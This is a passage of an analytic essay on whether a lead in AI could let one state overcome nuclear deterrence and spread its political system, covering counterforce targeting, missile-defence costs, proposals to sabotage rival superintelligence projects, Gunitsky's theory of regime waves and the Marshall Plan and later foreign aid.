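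Silos are the easiest part of an arsenal to find. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. Lieber and Press note that the United States could at times follow every deployed Soviet missile submarine during the Cold War. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), replied that Lieber and Press had no valid technical basis for extending their argument to America's own submarines. Both claims can be true because Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

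AI might help an attacker combine faint signals from many sensors and search more satellite images than human analysts could. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching for mobile missiles, but he expects submarines to remain very hard to find. In both cases the defender can respond, often cheaply. Decoys and netting over roads, for example, don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

The attacker also has to succeed against every target at once. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten, and a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese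 nuclear weapon, and then whether the president would risk the country on it.

#### The cost of defence

An attack would not have to destroy every enemy missile if missile defence could stop the ones that survived. Such a defence has to track objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, a system the United States is considering might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

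In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could change the economics of missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will lose a spending race. But much of the price of military equipment pays for engineering, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. Pimpale imagines interceptors costing $100,000 each for the side with better AI, while its rival still pays $1 million for a missile. The rival would then lose the race. The same savings would apply to satellites and other equipment for finding the rival's weapons.

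The example is more favourable than Pimpale's forecast. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. If it became only ten times cheaper, it would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. The rival could then make defence cost more than attack by adding decoys, which cost much less than missiles. But a country that had outgrown its rivals could afford to spend far more than they did, so success under premise 2 would make premise 4 more likely even if the costs were unfavourable.

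Cyberattacks on command networks are harder to assess. Winter-Levy considers them the most plausible way for AI to matter, perhaps by delaying a response while other attacks proceed. Ferguson reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, so a leader might have only a brief opportunity. Nuclear states also prepare for the loss of their command networks. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

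#### How certain an attacker would have to be

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth the risk. The value of victory has to exceed

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the rival completely, D is the damage from retaliation if the attempt fails, and I is the cost of the attack itself. If the attack costs 10 units and retaliation costs 1,000, the threshold changes as follows.

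| Chance of disarming the rival | Value that victory must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 99% | 20 |

Better technology could therefore weaken deterrence considerably even before success was certain. But the formula assumes that leaders care only about average outcomes, and many would refuse even a 1 percent chance of losing their largest cities. Most academic specialists believe that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10 percent would devastate the attacker. American policymakers, however, have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that assumption is right, even a partial ability to disarm a rival could make threats against it more believable.

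*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to AGI lacks even this restraint, because whoever builds AGI first will dominate any country that waits. However, the model assumes that AGI gives absolute domination in every field. If second-strike forces survive, the loser of the race can still threaten retaliation, and the formula for the nuclear case still applies.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. New satellites and interceptors would warn those states, but better analysis of images the leading state already had might not. Very fast progress could therefore leave an arsenal vulnerable for a short period without its owner knowing. But the leading state's armed forces would need time to test the new methods and plan around them, and the rival might close the gap in that time.

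Even a lead of many months in AI models seems unlikely to let anyone disarm Russia or the United States. China's smaller force is more exposed, and North Korea's is more exposed still, which fits Lieber and Press's expectation that technology will widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers. A Chinese lead would threaten the United States less than an equal American lead would threaten China, mainly because American submarines can sail directly into two oceans. None of these judgments would be secure if a few months of progress came to equal decades of research at today's pace.

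As long as deterrence lasts, it limits what a leader can demand. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success making it do things it strongly opposes. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A leader that could not coerce any of them could still defeat most other countries, except those a nuclear power was willing to defend. So premise 4 could hold for most of the world even if it fails for the leader's main rivals, and that may be enough for the leader's system to spread widely.

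### Sabotaging a project that nears dominance

States that feared losing their deterrent might act while they still had it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect such states to attack a rival's project to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Groves recommended the same response to rival atomic weapons projects in 1946. The paper distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" over all rivals from "subnuclear dominance", which is superiority below the nuclear level.

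Their proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to disable any that was close to giving its owner dominance. A power carrying out the threat would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems did the research on their successors without human help. If every government expected its rivals to sabotage such a project, none would have much reason to start one. If the threat worked, it would undermine both premise 3 and premise 4, because rivals could stop the leader without catching up.

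Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), contrast nuclear deterrence with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually tell who launched it, and retaliation is very likely to succeed. AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, nobody knows how well sabotage would work, and governments have not agreed on what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), reply that this is the wrong comparison because MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than on retaliation, so a saboteur could act without being identified. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

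Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but the United States, China and Russia all have them. China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s is a closer precedent. The Kennedy administration considered attacking it and sounded out Moscow about cooperating. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. The United States held back even though China couldn't have retaliated against American cities. Governments might take superintelligence more seriously than one more nuclear power, but this case makes it harder to assume that they would act.

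Another objection is that the penalty of sabotage may be too small to deter a government from racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a government that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose dominance is worth ten times the cost of the project, and sabotage costs the government only the project. Racing is then the better bet unless sabotage has more than a 91 percent chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project and force its owner to spend money on protection, and that a government that pressed ahead anyway would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it leaves much less reason to hope that the threat alone would stop governments from racing.

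Rivals would also have to notice the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether they could see enough of each other's progress, and *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that progress has to be both visible and stoppable. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that at least the start of automation may be gradual. AI was speeding up the company's research before it could do all the work itself, so a foreign government would have had no obvious signal to act.

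Sabotage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects from covert interference, only the threat of missile attacks will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that Washington has no clear policy on how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of its AI, which it considers a significant gap in American strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja think that some ambiguity is useful and that rivals would be tempted to attack one another's projects even if no one adopted MAIM. They want governments to discuss limits and inspections first so that an attack is less likely to be a surprise.

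Governments could also try to stop a rival's project by taking control of its chip supply. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Ferguson thinks China might try to gain control of the chip supply without an invasion, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

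*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to dominate them. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow, design hardware that prevents some uses, or change who has the authority to go to war. These measures would reassure a rival only if it could check that they were still in force. Checking would be especially difficult if a small group controlled the models, since it could rewrite the rules in secret.

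## What happens to other countries' regimes when a great power rises

Premise 5 is that if one country dominated most of the world, its political system would spread to others. Dominance wouldn't guarantee this, because the country could leave other countries' institutions alone. The twentieth century offers some support for the premise. New European states adopted parliaments after 1918, communist governments took over eastern Europe after 1945, and democracy spread through eastern Europe and parts of Africa after 1989. Each time, one great power had just become much stronger or weaker relative to the others.

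*From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky, 2014) builds a theory on this pattern, and his 2017 book, *Aftershocks*, extends it. A country that has just won a great war often has troops on foreign soil, and the war makes it cheaper and easier to justify keeping them there. It can also quickly build networks of trade and patronage by lending money and opening its markets. Its success also influences foreigners, who learn more from seeing which systems cope with a war or a depression than from governments' praise of their own systems. These three advantages correspond to coercion, inducement and emulation. When a great power suddenly declines, it withdraws its troops and stops providing money, and its ideas lose their appeal.

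Waves of regime change can also start without a great power rising or falling. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people in a street all put up their umbrellas because it starts to rain, not because they are copying one another. A hegemonic shock, the rise or fall of a great power, is like the rain because it affects many countries at once. There was no such shock just before the revolutions of 1848 or the Arab Spring of 2011, and rebels took their cue from neighbouring countries. The two processes can also combine. If Gunitsky is right, a rising power can change distant countries at the same time, without its system first spreading from neighbour to neighbour.

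### Telling coercion, inducement and emulation apart

A practical way to classify a regime change is to ask what the country's leaders expected the great power to do if they refused. If they expected it to send soldiers, the change was coercion, even if nobody had threatened them openly. If they expected to lose money or access to markets, it was inducement. If they expected no consequences but changed because the great power's system seemed to work better, it was emulation.

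The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 is hard to classify because it involved both a home-grown movement that admired the Soviet Union and pressure from Moscow. Coercion seems to have been decisive. Soviet troops had left at the end of 1945, and the Communists had won 38 percent of the vote in the 1946 election, more than any other party. They took full power with their own police, militia and trade unions. But the government already knew that it could not defy Moscow. In July 1947 it had agreed to attend talks about American aid, then withdrew within days because Stalin objected. President Edvard Beneš gave in to the Communists the next year partly because he feared Soviet intervention. If the Communists had had fewer supporters, Stalin might have needed to invade.

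Benin, in West Africa, dropped Marxism-Leninism as its official ideology in December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall fell, and held free elections in 1991. Inducement fits this case best, because the government was bankrupt, could not pay its officials, and needed help from France and other Western lenders, who wanted reform. Nobody was threatening to invade. The timing also suggests some emulation, since the strikers and protesters who did much to bring about the change may have been encouraged by events in Europe.

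Sorting cases this way helps predict what happens when the great power loses interest. A government that rules only because of a foreign army is in danger once the army leaves, but one that copied foreign institutions because they worked has no obvious reason to drop them.

### Coercion in eastern Europe

The Red Army occupied most of eastern Europe in 1945. In Hungary's election that November, the Communists won 17 percent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party 57 percent. Soviet commanders insisted on a coalition, in which the Communists soon ran the interior ministry, which controlled the police. They arrested or frightened off their rivals one group at a time, and by 1949 Hungary was a one-party state. Communists took power in much the same way in Poland, Romania and Bulgaria.

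Force also kept these governments in power. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956. In 1968 the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop reforms that the country's own Communist leaders had begun. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, a policy known as the Brezhnev Doctrine.

Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned the doctrine in the late 1980s. Poland's Communists lost an election in June 1989 and gave up the prime minister's office in August, and the Soviet army did not intervene. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, list nine communist countries in Europe, including Russia, that became democracies between 1989 and 1993. Dissidents in several of them had been demanding reform for decades but, as Gunitsky points out, could achieve little until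 Soviet policy changed.

Several communist governments that had come to power mainly through their own revolutions survived the Soviet collapse, including those of China, Vietnam and Cuba. North Korea's government also survived, even though Soviet occupiers had installed it, so a regime's origin doesn't determine whether it lasts. A political system imposed under occupation can also outlast the occupation. American officials drafted Japan's democratic constitution in 1946, and Japan kept it after the occupation ended in 1952.

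Coercion was expensive for the Soviet Union, which still had more than half a million soldiers in eastern Europe in the late 1980s. Machines that did the work of soldiers and police would make coercion much cheaper.

### The statistical test

Gunitsky tested the theory on data from 1900 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. The main version of the test uses 7,144 observations to predict how democratic a country was from the previous year's change in the United States' share of the power held by leading states.

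The usual measure of power in the test is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The test uses two measures of democracy. One is the Polity IV score, which runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to +10 for a full democracy, and the other classifies each country as a democracy or not.

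Other factors affect whether a country is democratic, so the test controls for income per person, economic growth, the share of neighbours that were democracies, recent transitions among neighbours, and the share of countries worldwide that were democracies. It also controls for each country's history of democracy and autocracy, and whether it was a former British colony or a Muslim state. A second version adds more controls for region and culture, and a third averages the change in American power over five years.

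The estimates in the table come from the article's supplement, *Robustness Checks*, and their standard errors are in brackets. An estimate normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Measure of democracy and version of the test | Power measured by CINC | Power measured by GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Polity score, main controls | 2.56 (0.70) | 3.80 (1.20) |
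| Polity score, extra controls | 2.37 (0.66) | 3.41 (1.13) |
| Polity score, five-year average | 16.86 (3.46) | 19.26 (5.56) |
| Democracy or not, main controls | 1.11 (0.57) | 2.08 (1.03) |
| Democracy or not, extra controls | 0.85 (0.54) | 1.60 (1.00) |
| Democracy or not, five-year average | 7.47 (3.27) | 12.16 (4.80) |

Ten of the twelve estimates are significant, and the two exceptions both use the yes-or-no measure with the extra controls. Replacing CINC with GDP makes little difference to the pattern, perhaps because the two measures of American power usually moved together, with a correlation of 0.79.

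The effects look small for any single country. If the American share is a fraction between 0 and 1, as CINC scores are, a gain of ten percentage points in one year goes with a Polity score about a quarter of a point higher the next year, on a scale from −10 to +10. A gain of thirty points over five years goes with a score about one point higher. By comparison, a country whose neighbours were all democracies scored about 4.5 points higher than a similar country with no democratic neighbours. But a shift in American power affects every country at once. In a world of 60 countries, an average rise of one point could mean that three countries had moved from the bottom of the scale to the top while the rest stayed the same.

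Last year's score is by far the best predictor of this year's. Controlling for it reduces the first estimate in the table from 2.56 to 1.01, but the estimate remains significant.

*Robustness Checks* also compares each country with itself over time as different great powers rose. Polity scores went up when the United States gained power and down when the Soviet Union or Nazi Germany did. However, the German estimate rests on only about 520 observations and is significant only in the five-year version. The supplement reports that result as significant at the 99 percent level, but the estimate is about 2.5 times its standard error, which falls just short of that level on the usual two-sided test.

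These results are weaker evidence than 7,144 observations might suggest. The American share changed by the same amount for every country in a given year, so the test has only about a hundred separate values of its main variable. If ten countries became democracies in 1919, they count almost as ten separate pieces of evidence about America's rise, even if they were all reacting to something else that happened that year. Grouping the errors by country, as the test does, doesn't fix this. The results for the great powers aren't independent either, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the others. And the Polity score measures only democracy, so a country that became an ordinary military dictatorship would count in favour of the theory just as much as one that became communist.

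### Whether the shock came first

The case studies depend on four shocks: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), the political scientists David Edelstein and Kyle Lascurettes question whether the Soviet collapse caused regime change or resulted from it.

Lascurettes found that the Soviet Union had a higher CINC score, a measure of national power, than the United States in the mid-1980s. Its score fell only slightly from 1985 to 1988 and fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after Poland and its neighbours had begun to abandon communism. The Soviet Union lost much of its power because it gave up control of those countries, so their regime changes may have caused the shock that was supposed to explain them.

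Gunitsky is willing to accept that Soviet domestic reforms caused the shock. He was trying to explain what happened in other countries, where a great power's decline led to a wave of changes regardless of what caused the decline. This is a good answer for countries such as Benin, but a weaker one for eastern Europe, because losing allies there was a large part of the Soviet decline. Moscow's willingness to use force in eastern Europe changed first, while it still had most of its tanks, steelworks and soldiers. A system that spreads by coercion may therefore depend on what a few people in the leading country want, and a new leader could end it without the country losing any strength.

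Edelstein also asks how anyone would recognise a shock while it was happening, especially without a war. The Great Depression is an awkward case because Germany never overtook the United States during the 1930s. Gunitsky counts it as a shock because fascism's prestige rose as Germany recovered and American capitalism seemed to be failing. Lascurettes found the historical evidence for this persuasive, but foreign observers can misjudge how well a system is working. Counting changes in prestige also makes the theory harder to refute, since a researcher could find a wave of regime change first and then look for a change in reputation to explain it. A fair test would define in advance how large a change counts as a shock, such as ten points in a leading power's share within five years.

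### Other explanations of waves

Waves might also arise by chance. Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, simulated the political history of the world's independent countries 1,000 times, month by month from the 1790s to 2023. A country could have a coup, a liberalisation or some other change of regime, and its democracy score could rise or fall. Changes in its region and in the rest of the world could influence what happened there next. The model contained no wars, economic crises or great powers, but it still produced about as many waves as the real record, which has three of democratisation and four of autocratisation. A wave here means a period of at least five years in which the global trend ran in one direction.

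The simulations don't fully remove the influence of great powers, though. Randahl estimated how often regimes change, and in which direction, from real history, including the changes after the world wars. Countries also enter the simulation on the dates they actually became independent, and in the main version they start with their actual democracy scores. Those dates may depend on hegemonic shocks. Suh, Griffiths and Gunitsky (2025) argue in *Hegemonic shocks and patterns of secession* that such shocks weaken ruling states and so set off waves of independence movements.

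Randahl only set out to see whether history was consistent with a stable process, and the number of waves can't show why they came when they did. Gunitsky's theory, unlike chance, predicts that waves follow shocks and favour the winner's system. But there are only four shocks to test this against. If each had an even chance of being followed by a wave in the predicted direction anyway, all four would fit the theory one time in sixteen. Gunitsky also knew about all four before he developed the theory.

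Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2016) raise a different objection in *Diffusion or Confusion?*. They argue that a shock first brings down the existing regime, and other countries' systems then influence whether a democracy or another dictatorship replaces it. In their 2014 version, which used data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004, the shocks were economic. A recession or debt crisis can leave a dictator unable to pay supporters and police. Neighbouring countries often have such crises at the same time because they sell similar goods and borrow from the same lenders, so their governments may fall together without copying one another. To check that political trouble wasn't causing the recessions, Houle and colleagues used changes in rainfall, which affect economic growth but can't be caused by politics.

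Houle and Kayser (2019), in *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization*, also criticise earlier studies for ignoring timing. Many tested only whether countries with democratic neighbours were more likely to become democracies. By that standard, Mexico's transition in 2000 would count as evidence of diffusion from the United States, even though the United States had been a democracy for about two centuries. Dictators can also learn from their neighbours. In the early 1990s, Togo's ruler adapted his methods after seeing what had happened in Benin. Houle and Kayser add that Dawn Brancati and Adrián Lucardi found no good evidence that protests for democracy spread across borders.

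The theories are more compatible than they seem, because the 2016 version includes international political shocks among the causes of collapse, and a hegemonic shock could be one of them. The two-step argument is a stronger objection to the idea that a successful example is enough to bring down a stable government. A leading power might still spread its system by influencing what replaces governments that fall for other reasons. Suppose 3 percent of the world's autocracies fall each year, and the leader's example raises the chance from 30 to 60 percent that a successor copies its system. After 20 years, about 27 percent of the original autocracies would have adopted the leader's system after their first collapse, compared with 14 percent without its influence.

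Some regimes are also unstable in themselves. *Why does Democratization Occur in Waves?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that systems that mix democratic and autocratic institutions rarely last, because their leaders are tempted to take more power and have to compete for it. A shock that left many countries with such mixed systems could therefore cause a second round of changes years later, which might not favour the leading power.

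### Whether the leader would want its own system abroad

Coercion and inducement spread the leader's system only if the leader wants them to. Lascurettes objects that Gunitsky offers no full theory of when a leader wants this. Replying in the roundtable by Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky suggests that it depends on how constrained the rising power is and how threatened it feels. After 1918 the United States was tightly constrained in Europe and faced no serious threat, so it did little to change European governments. After 1945 it had fewer constraints and a powerful enemy, so it did a great deal, including paying for the Marshall Plan. In the 1990s it had even fewer constraints but much less to fear. After the attacks of September 2001, it became more willing to impose governments by force.

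The leading power's own regime also influences regimes elsewhere. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that great powers can tip the balance between supporters and opponents of democracy in weaker countries. After 1815, the monarchies of Russia, Austria and Prussia helped put down liberal revolts abroad. A democratic hegemon is generally better for democracy, but how much better depends on its rivals. During the Cold War, the United States often preferred a friendly dictatorship to an elected government that might side with the Soviet Union, and it worked to bring down elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had less reason to support dictators.

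These arguments suggest that a close race could make the leader more willing to intervene abroad but less concerned with spreading its own institutions. An American government only slightly ahead of China might value other governments' loyalty over free elections. China might likewise accept an elected government that gave it what it wanted. So far China has mostly offered trade and business partnerships without promoting its form of government, although Gunitsky doubts that this restraint will last if its power keeps growing. A company with a large lead might care mainly about a country's laws on property, data and taxes, and about its elections only if voters could change those laws.

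### Whether a technological lead would be a shock

A lead in technology would count as a hegemonic shock only if it quickly changed the balance of power. Gunitsky accepts that his theory won't apply if this century has no sudden great-power crises. China's rise has been too gradual to count, but he thinks an economic crisis that discredited democracy could make it sudden. A few months' lead in AI models isn't a shock either, but the kind of runaway growth Davidson describes would be.

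The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961, which impressed governments around the world. Some new states borrowed from Soviet economic planning, but no wave of communist revolutions followed. Cuba became communist in those years, but its revolution had begun before the first satellite. The Soviet Union's lead in this one field had not made it richer than the United States or able to defeat it.

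CINC would be a poor way to detect a shock caused by AI. Better AI models would affect a country's score only indirectly, for example through the electricity that data centres use or through military spending. China overtook the United States on this index before the end of the 1990s, when most observers regarded the United States as the only superpower. GDP would be better but could also understate the change. If the American share of world output rose from 25 to 33 percent in five years, Gunitsky's GDP estimates would imply an average rise of only about 0.3 points in other countries' Polity scores. This is a rough figure because it treats a share of world output as a share of the leading powers' output. It also assumes that the United States would still be a democracy and that its rise would affect other countries as it did in the twentieth century.

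Foreigners would also have to see the lead and credit it to the leader's political system. A government could use a secret AI system to threaten another country, but nobody could copy a success they didn't know about. If American companies were far ahead, foreign officials might credit free markets, cheap capital or a few unusually good engineers, and only some of those explanations would be a reason to copy American institutions. If a classified project run by a small group produced the lead, they might conclude that secrecy and central control worked better than democracy.

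Evidence for the theory would be a large, rapid change in relative economic or military strength, followed within a few years by countries in different regions moving towards the leader's system. These would have to include countries that had not just had a recession and whose neighbours had not changed first. Records of what their leaders feared or hoped to gain would help show whether the cause was coercion, inducement or emulation. If the leader pulled far ahead for a decade and other countries' regimes changed no more often than before, and in no particular direction, that would count against premise 5. At the end of 2026 the test hasn't begun, because neither the American nor the Chinese share of world output has jumped.

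## Subsidy: paying others to adopt a system

A leading power that can't or won't use force may still be able to pay others to adopt the institutions it wants. Of the channels in premise 5, subsidy depends most directly on premise 2, because a richer leader can more easily afford the same payment.

Leaders will usually adopt a reform if they are paid more than the reform would make them lose. Suppose independent courts would cost a ruler $50 million a year in lost bribes and favours, and a foreign government offers $80 million a year for as long as the courts stay independent. The ruler accepts. If the payments stop after five years, the ruler gains by bringing the judges back under control and will probably do so.

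The courts could stay independent after the payments ended if they had changed who holds power. During those five years, the judges might have protected an opposition party that went on to win an election. Or new factories might have opened, with owners who relied on the courts and paid much of the country's tax. A government that depended on either group would keep the courts independent without being paid to.

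Subsidies can't buy some reforms. A ruler who expects to lose a free election and then go to prison won't hold one for any sum, because a successor would control the money.

Donors may also prefer to buy policy concessions, such as military bases or diplomatic support, instead of reform. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith applied their selectorate theory to this choice in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007). Suppose hosting a foreign military base costs each citizen the equivalent of $10. A president who needs five million voters has to compensate them with $50 million, while a dictator who needs a thousand supporters has to compensate them with only $10,000. The donor can therefore buy the concession more cheaply from the dictator, and has a reason to keep the dictator in office.

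### How economic dominance changes the price

Suppose world output is 1,000 units and a client country produces 10. A leader that produces 250 units, roughly the American share today, can give the client half a percent of its own output, which is 1.25 units, or 12.5 percent of the client's output. If the leader produces 900 units, giving half a percent puts the same burden on its taxpayers but provides 4.5 units, or 45 percent of the client's output.

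The difference is even greater if the leader wants to pay every other country and not just one.

| Leader's output | Half a percent of it, as a share of one client's income | Cost of giving every other country 12.5% of its income, as a share of the leader's output |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 600 | 30% | 8.3% |
| 900 | 45% | 1.4% |

A leader with 250 units can afford only a few clients on these terms, but one with 900 could pay the whole world without much strain. The United States has spent a similar share of its income on aid before. Swaminomics' *Marshall Plan*, a newspaper column, says that all American aid averaged 1.5 percent of national income between 1948 and 1951 and peaked at about 3 percent in 1948.

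The example understates how much the leader could offer a single client. If the leader grew to 90 percent of world output while the others' output stayed the same, it would produce 6,750 units and they would produce 750. Half a percent of the leader's output would then be more than three times the client's income.

A dominant leader also faces no competing bidders. While the leader has 250 units, a rival with 200 can match its offer to a client for about 0.6 percent of its own output, so the client can use each offer to bargain for a better one. Once the leader has 900 of the world's 1,000 units, a rival with half of what remains would have to spend 9 percent of its output to match an offer of 4.5 units, so clients would have to accept the leader's terms or go without a subsidy.

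### The Marshall Plan

The Marshall Plan is the best-known attempt to use money to change other countries' economies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, the United States gave 16 European countries about $13.3 billion between 1948 and 1951 ($143 billion in 2017 prices). The Europeans had asked for $19 billion.

The United States set conditions before it agreed to pay for the Marshall Plan. The Europeans had to commit to production programmes, take immediate steps to stabilise their currencies and finances, and show more determination to lower trade barriers. They also had to seek dollars from other sources, such as the World Bank, accept joint responsibility for the results and set up an organisation to coordinate the work. The Soviet Union refused to take part, objecting that it would have to reveal its economic plans, and made its satellites refuse too.

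The United States kept some control after handing over the aid. For each dollar a government received in grants, it had to put an equal value of its own currency into a fund, which it could spend only with American approval. In 1948, for example, American officials held back some of France's fund until the French government committed to controlling its budget.

In a 1991 paper, the economists J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen called the Marshall Plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning a programme of aid in return for economic reform. They judged that the aid, which came to less than 3 percent of the recipients' combined national income, was too small to have sped up the recovery much by paying for investment, repairing infrastructure or relieving shortages. They thought the conditions attached to the aid mattered more, because these pushed governments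 to balance their budgets, free prices and open up to trade. Without the conditions, they suggested, western Europe might have kept its wartime controls and grown slowly, as Argentina did.

This argument is historical and can't be tested against a western Europe that received no aid. Crafts (2011) describes the best-known dissent, by the historian Alan Milward, who agreed that the money had little direct effect on growth but thought the United States couldn't rebuild Europe to its own design. Britain's experience supports Milward's view. Britain received more Marshall aid than any other country, but its Labour government nationalised the gas industry and passed a law to nationalise steel while the money was arriving. The aid's conditions probably moved recipients towards freer markets, but each kept much of its own system.

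Conditions also seem to work much less well where the government doesn't already want the reform. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson (2000) studied 220 reform programmes that the World Bank supported in developing countries. Domestic politics, such as whether the government was elected, helped predict which programmes succeeded, while the Bank's effort did not. Most western European governments in 1948 wanted to trade and recover, and already had working courts and tax offices. A leader trying to replace a hostile government's institutions would have a harder job than the Marshall Plan's officials.

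In Italy, aid may have helped decide who governed. A month before the April 1948 election, Marshall, then secretary of state, warned that Italians would get no more help if they voted the Communists into power. The Christian Democrats won with 48.5 percent of the vote and led nearly every Italian government until the early 1990s, four decades after the plan ended. But the Catholic Church also campaigned for them, and the CIA secretly gave them money, so it is hard to know how much Marshall's threat contributed.

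The plan also depended on American politics. Congress authorised the money one year at a time, and President Truman had to persuade a Republican majority, some of whose members called the plan "money down a rat hole". His administration sent cabinet members around the country to give speeches, and a committee of prominent citizens circulated petitions. A small group that controlled its government could pay whomever it liked without persuading a legislature or the public. It could also stop paying at any time, so a foreign ruler would have less reason to make a difficult reform in return for its promises.

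### What aid has bought since

Economists have tried to measure the effect of aid by finding cases where the amount changed for reasons unrelated to the recipient. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Countries hold these seats for two years and can't serve two terms in a row, so Kuziemko and Werker could compare the same country's aid before, during and after its term. While a developing country was on the council, its American aid rose by an average of 59 percent, or about $16 million a year. In years when the council dealt with especially important matters, the increase was about $45 million. Aid fell back almost as soon as the term ended.

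Given the timing, the United States was probably paying for votes rather than responding to need. A government can supply votes without changing anything at home, but the money may still have harmed some of the countries that received it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) found that countries elected to the council grew more slowly than similar countries, became less democratic and restricted their press more, especially if they were not already democracies. They suspected that the extra money helped rulers stay in power. Countries don't join the council at random, though, so other differences could explain part of this.

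In *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (2017), Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov tested whether aid can improve institutions. The presidency of the Council of the European Union rotates among member states every six months in a fixed order. Former colonies received more EU aid when their old colonial power held the presidency while the EU was drawing up its budget. Carnegie and Marinov estimated the effects of aid using only the variation caused by this rotation. They found that aid improved human rights and democracy, but the improvements faded soon after the extra aid did. They attribute the improvements to the aid's conditions, since the EU could suspend payments to governments that abused human rights.

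The study has a weakness much like the one in Gunitsky's data, because the EU has only a few former colonial powers and all of France's former colonies get their turn at the same time. A French presidency might also bring those countries diplomatic attention that has its own effect. Still, as the example of the ruler and the courts predicts, the governments behaved better while they benefited from it and mostly stopped when the benefit ended.

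Threats to withhold aid work only if recipients believe them. Thad Dunning (2004) found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1987 and 1997 but none in the preceding years. During the Cold War, a dictator could ignore Western demands because Western governments feared losing an ally to Moscow. A leader in a close technological race would have the same problem, while one without a serious rival could insist on its conditions. Economic dominance would therefore make reform easier to enforce, in addition to making it more affordable to fund.

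### American AI exports

The main American programme for spreading AI abroad began with an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. CyberScoop quotes its aim of ensuring that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), an official hopes that the world will build on American "technology, standards, and values". Both statements come close to premise 5.

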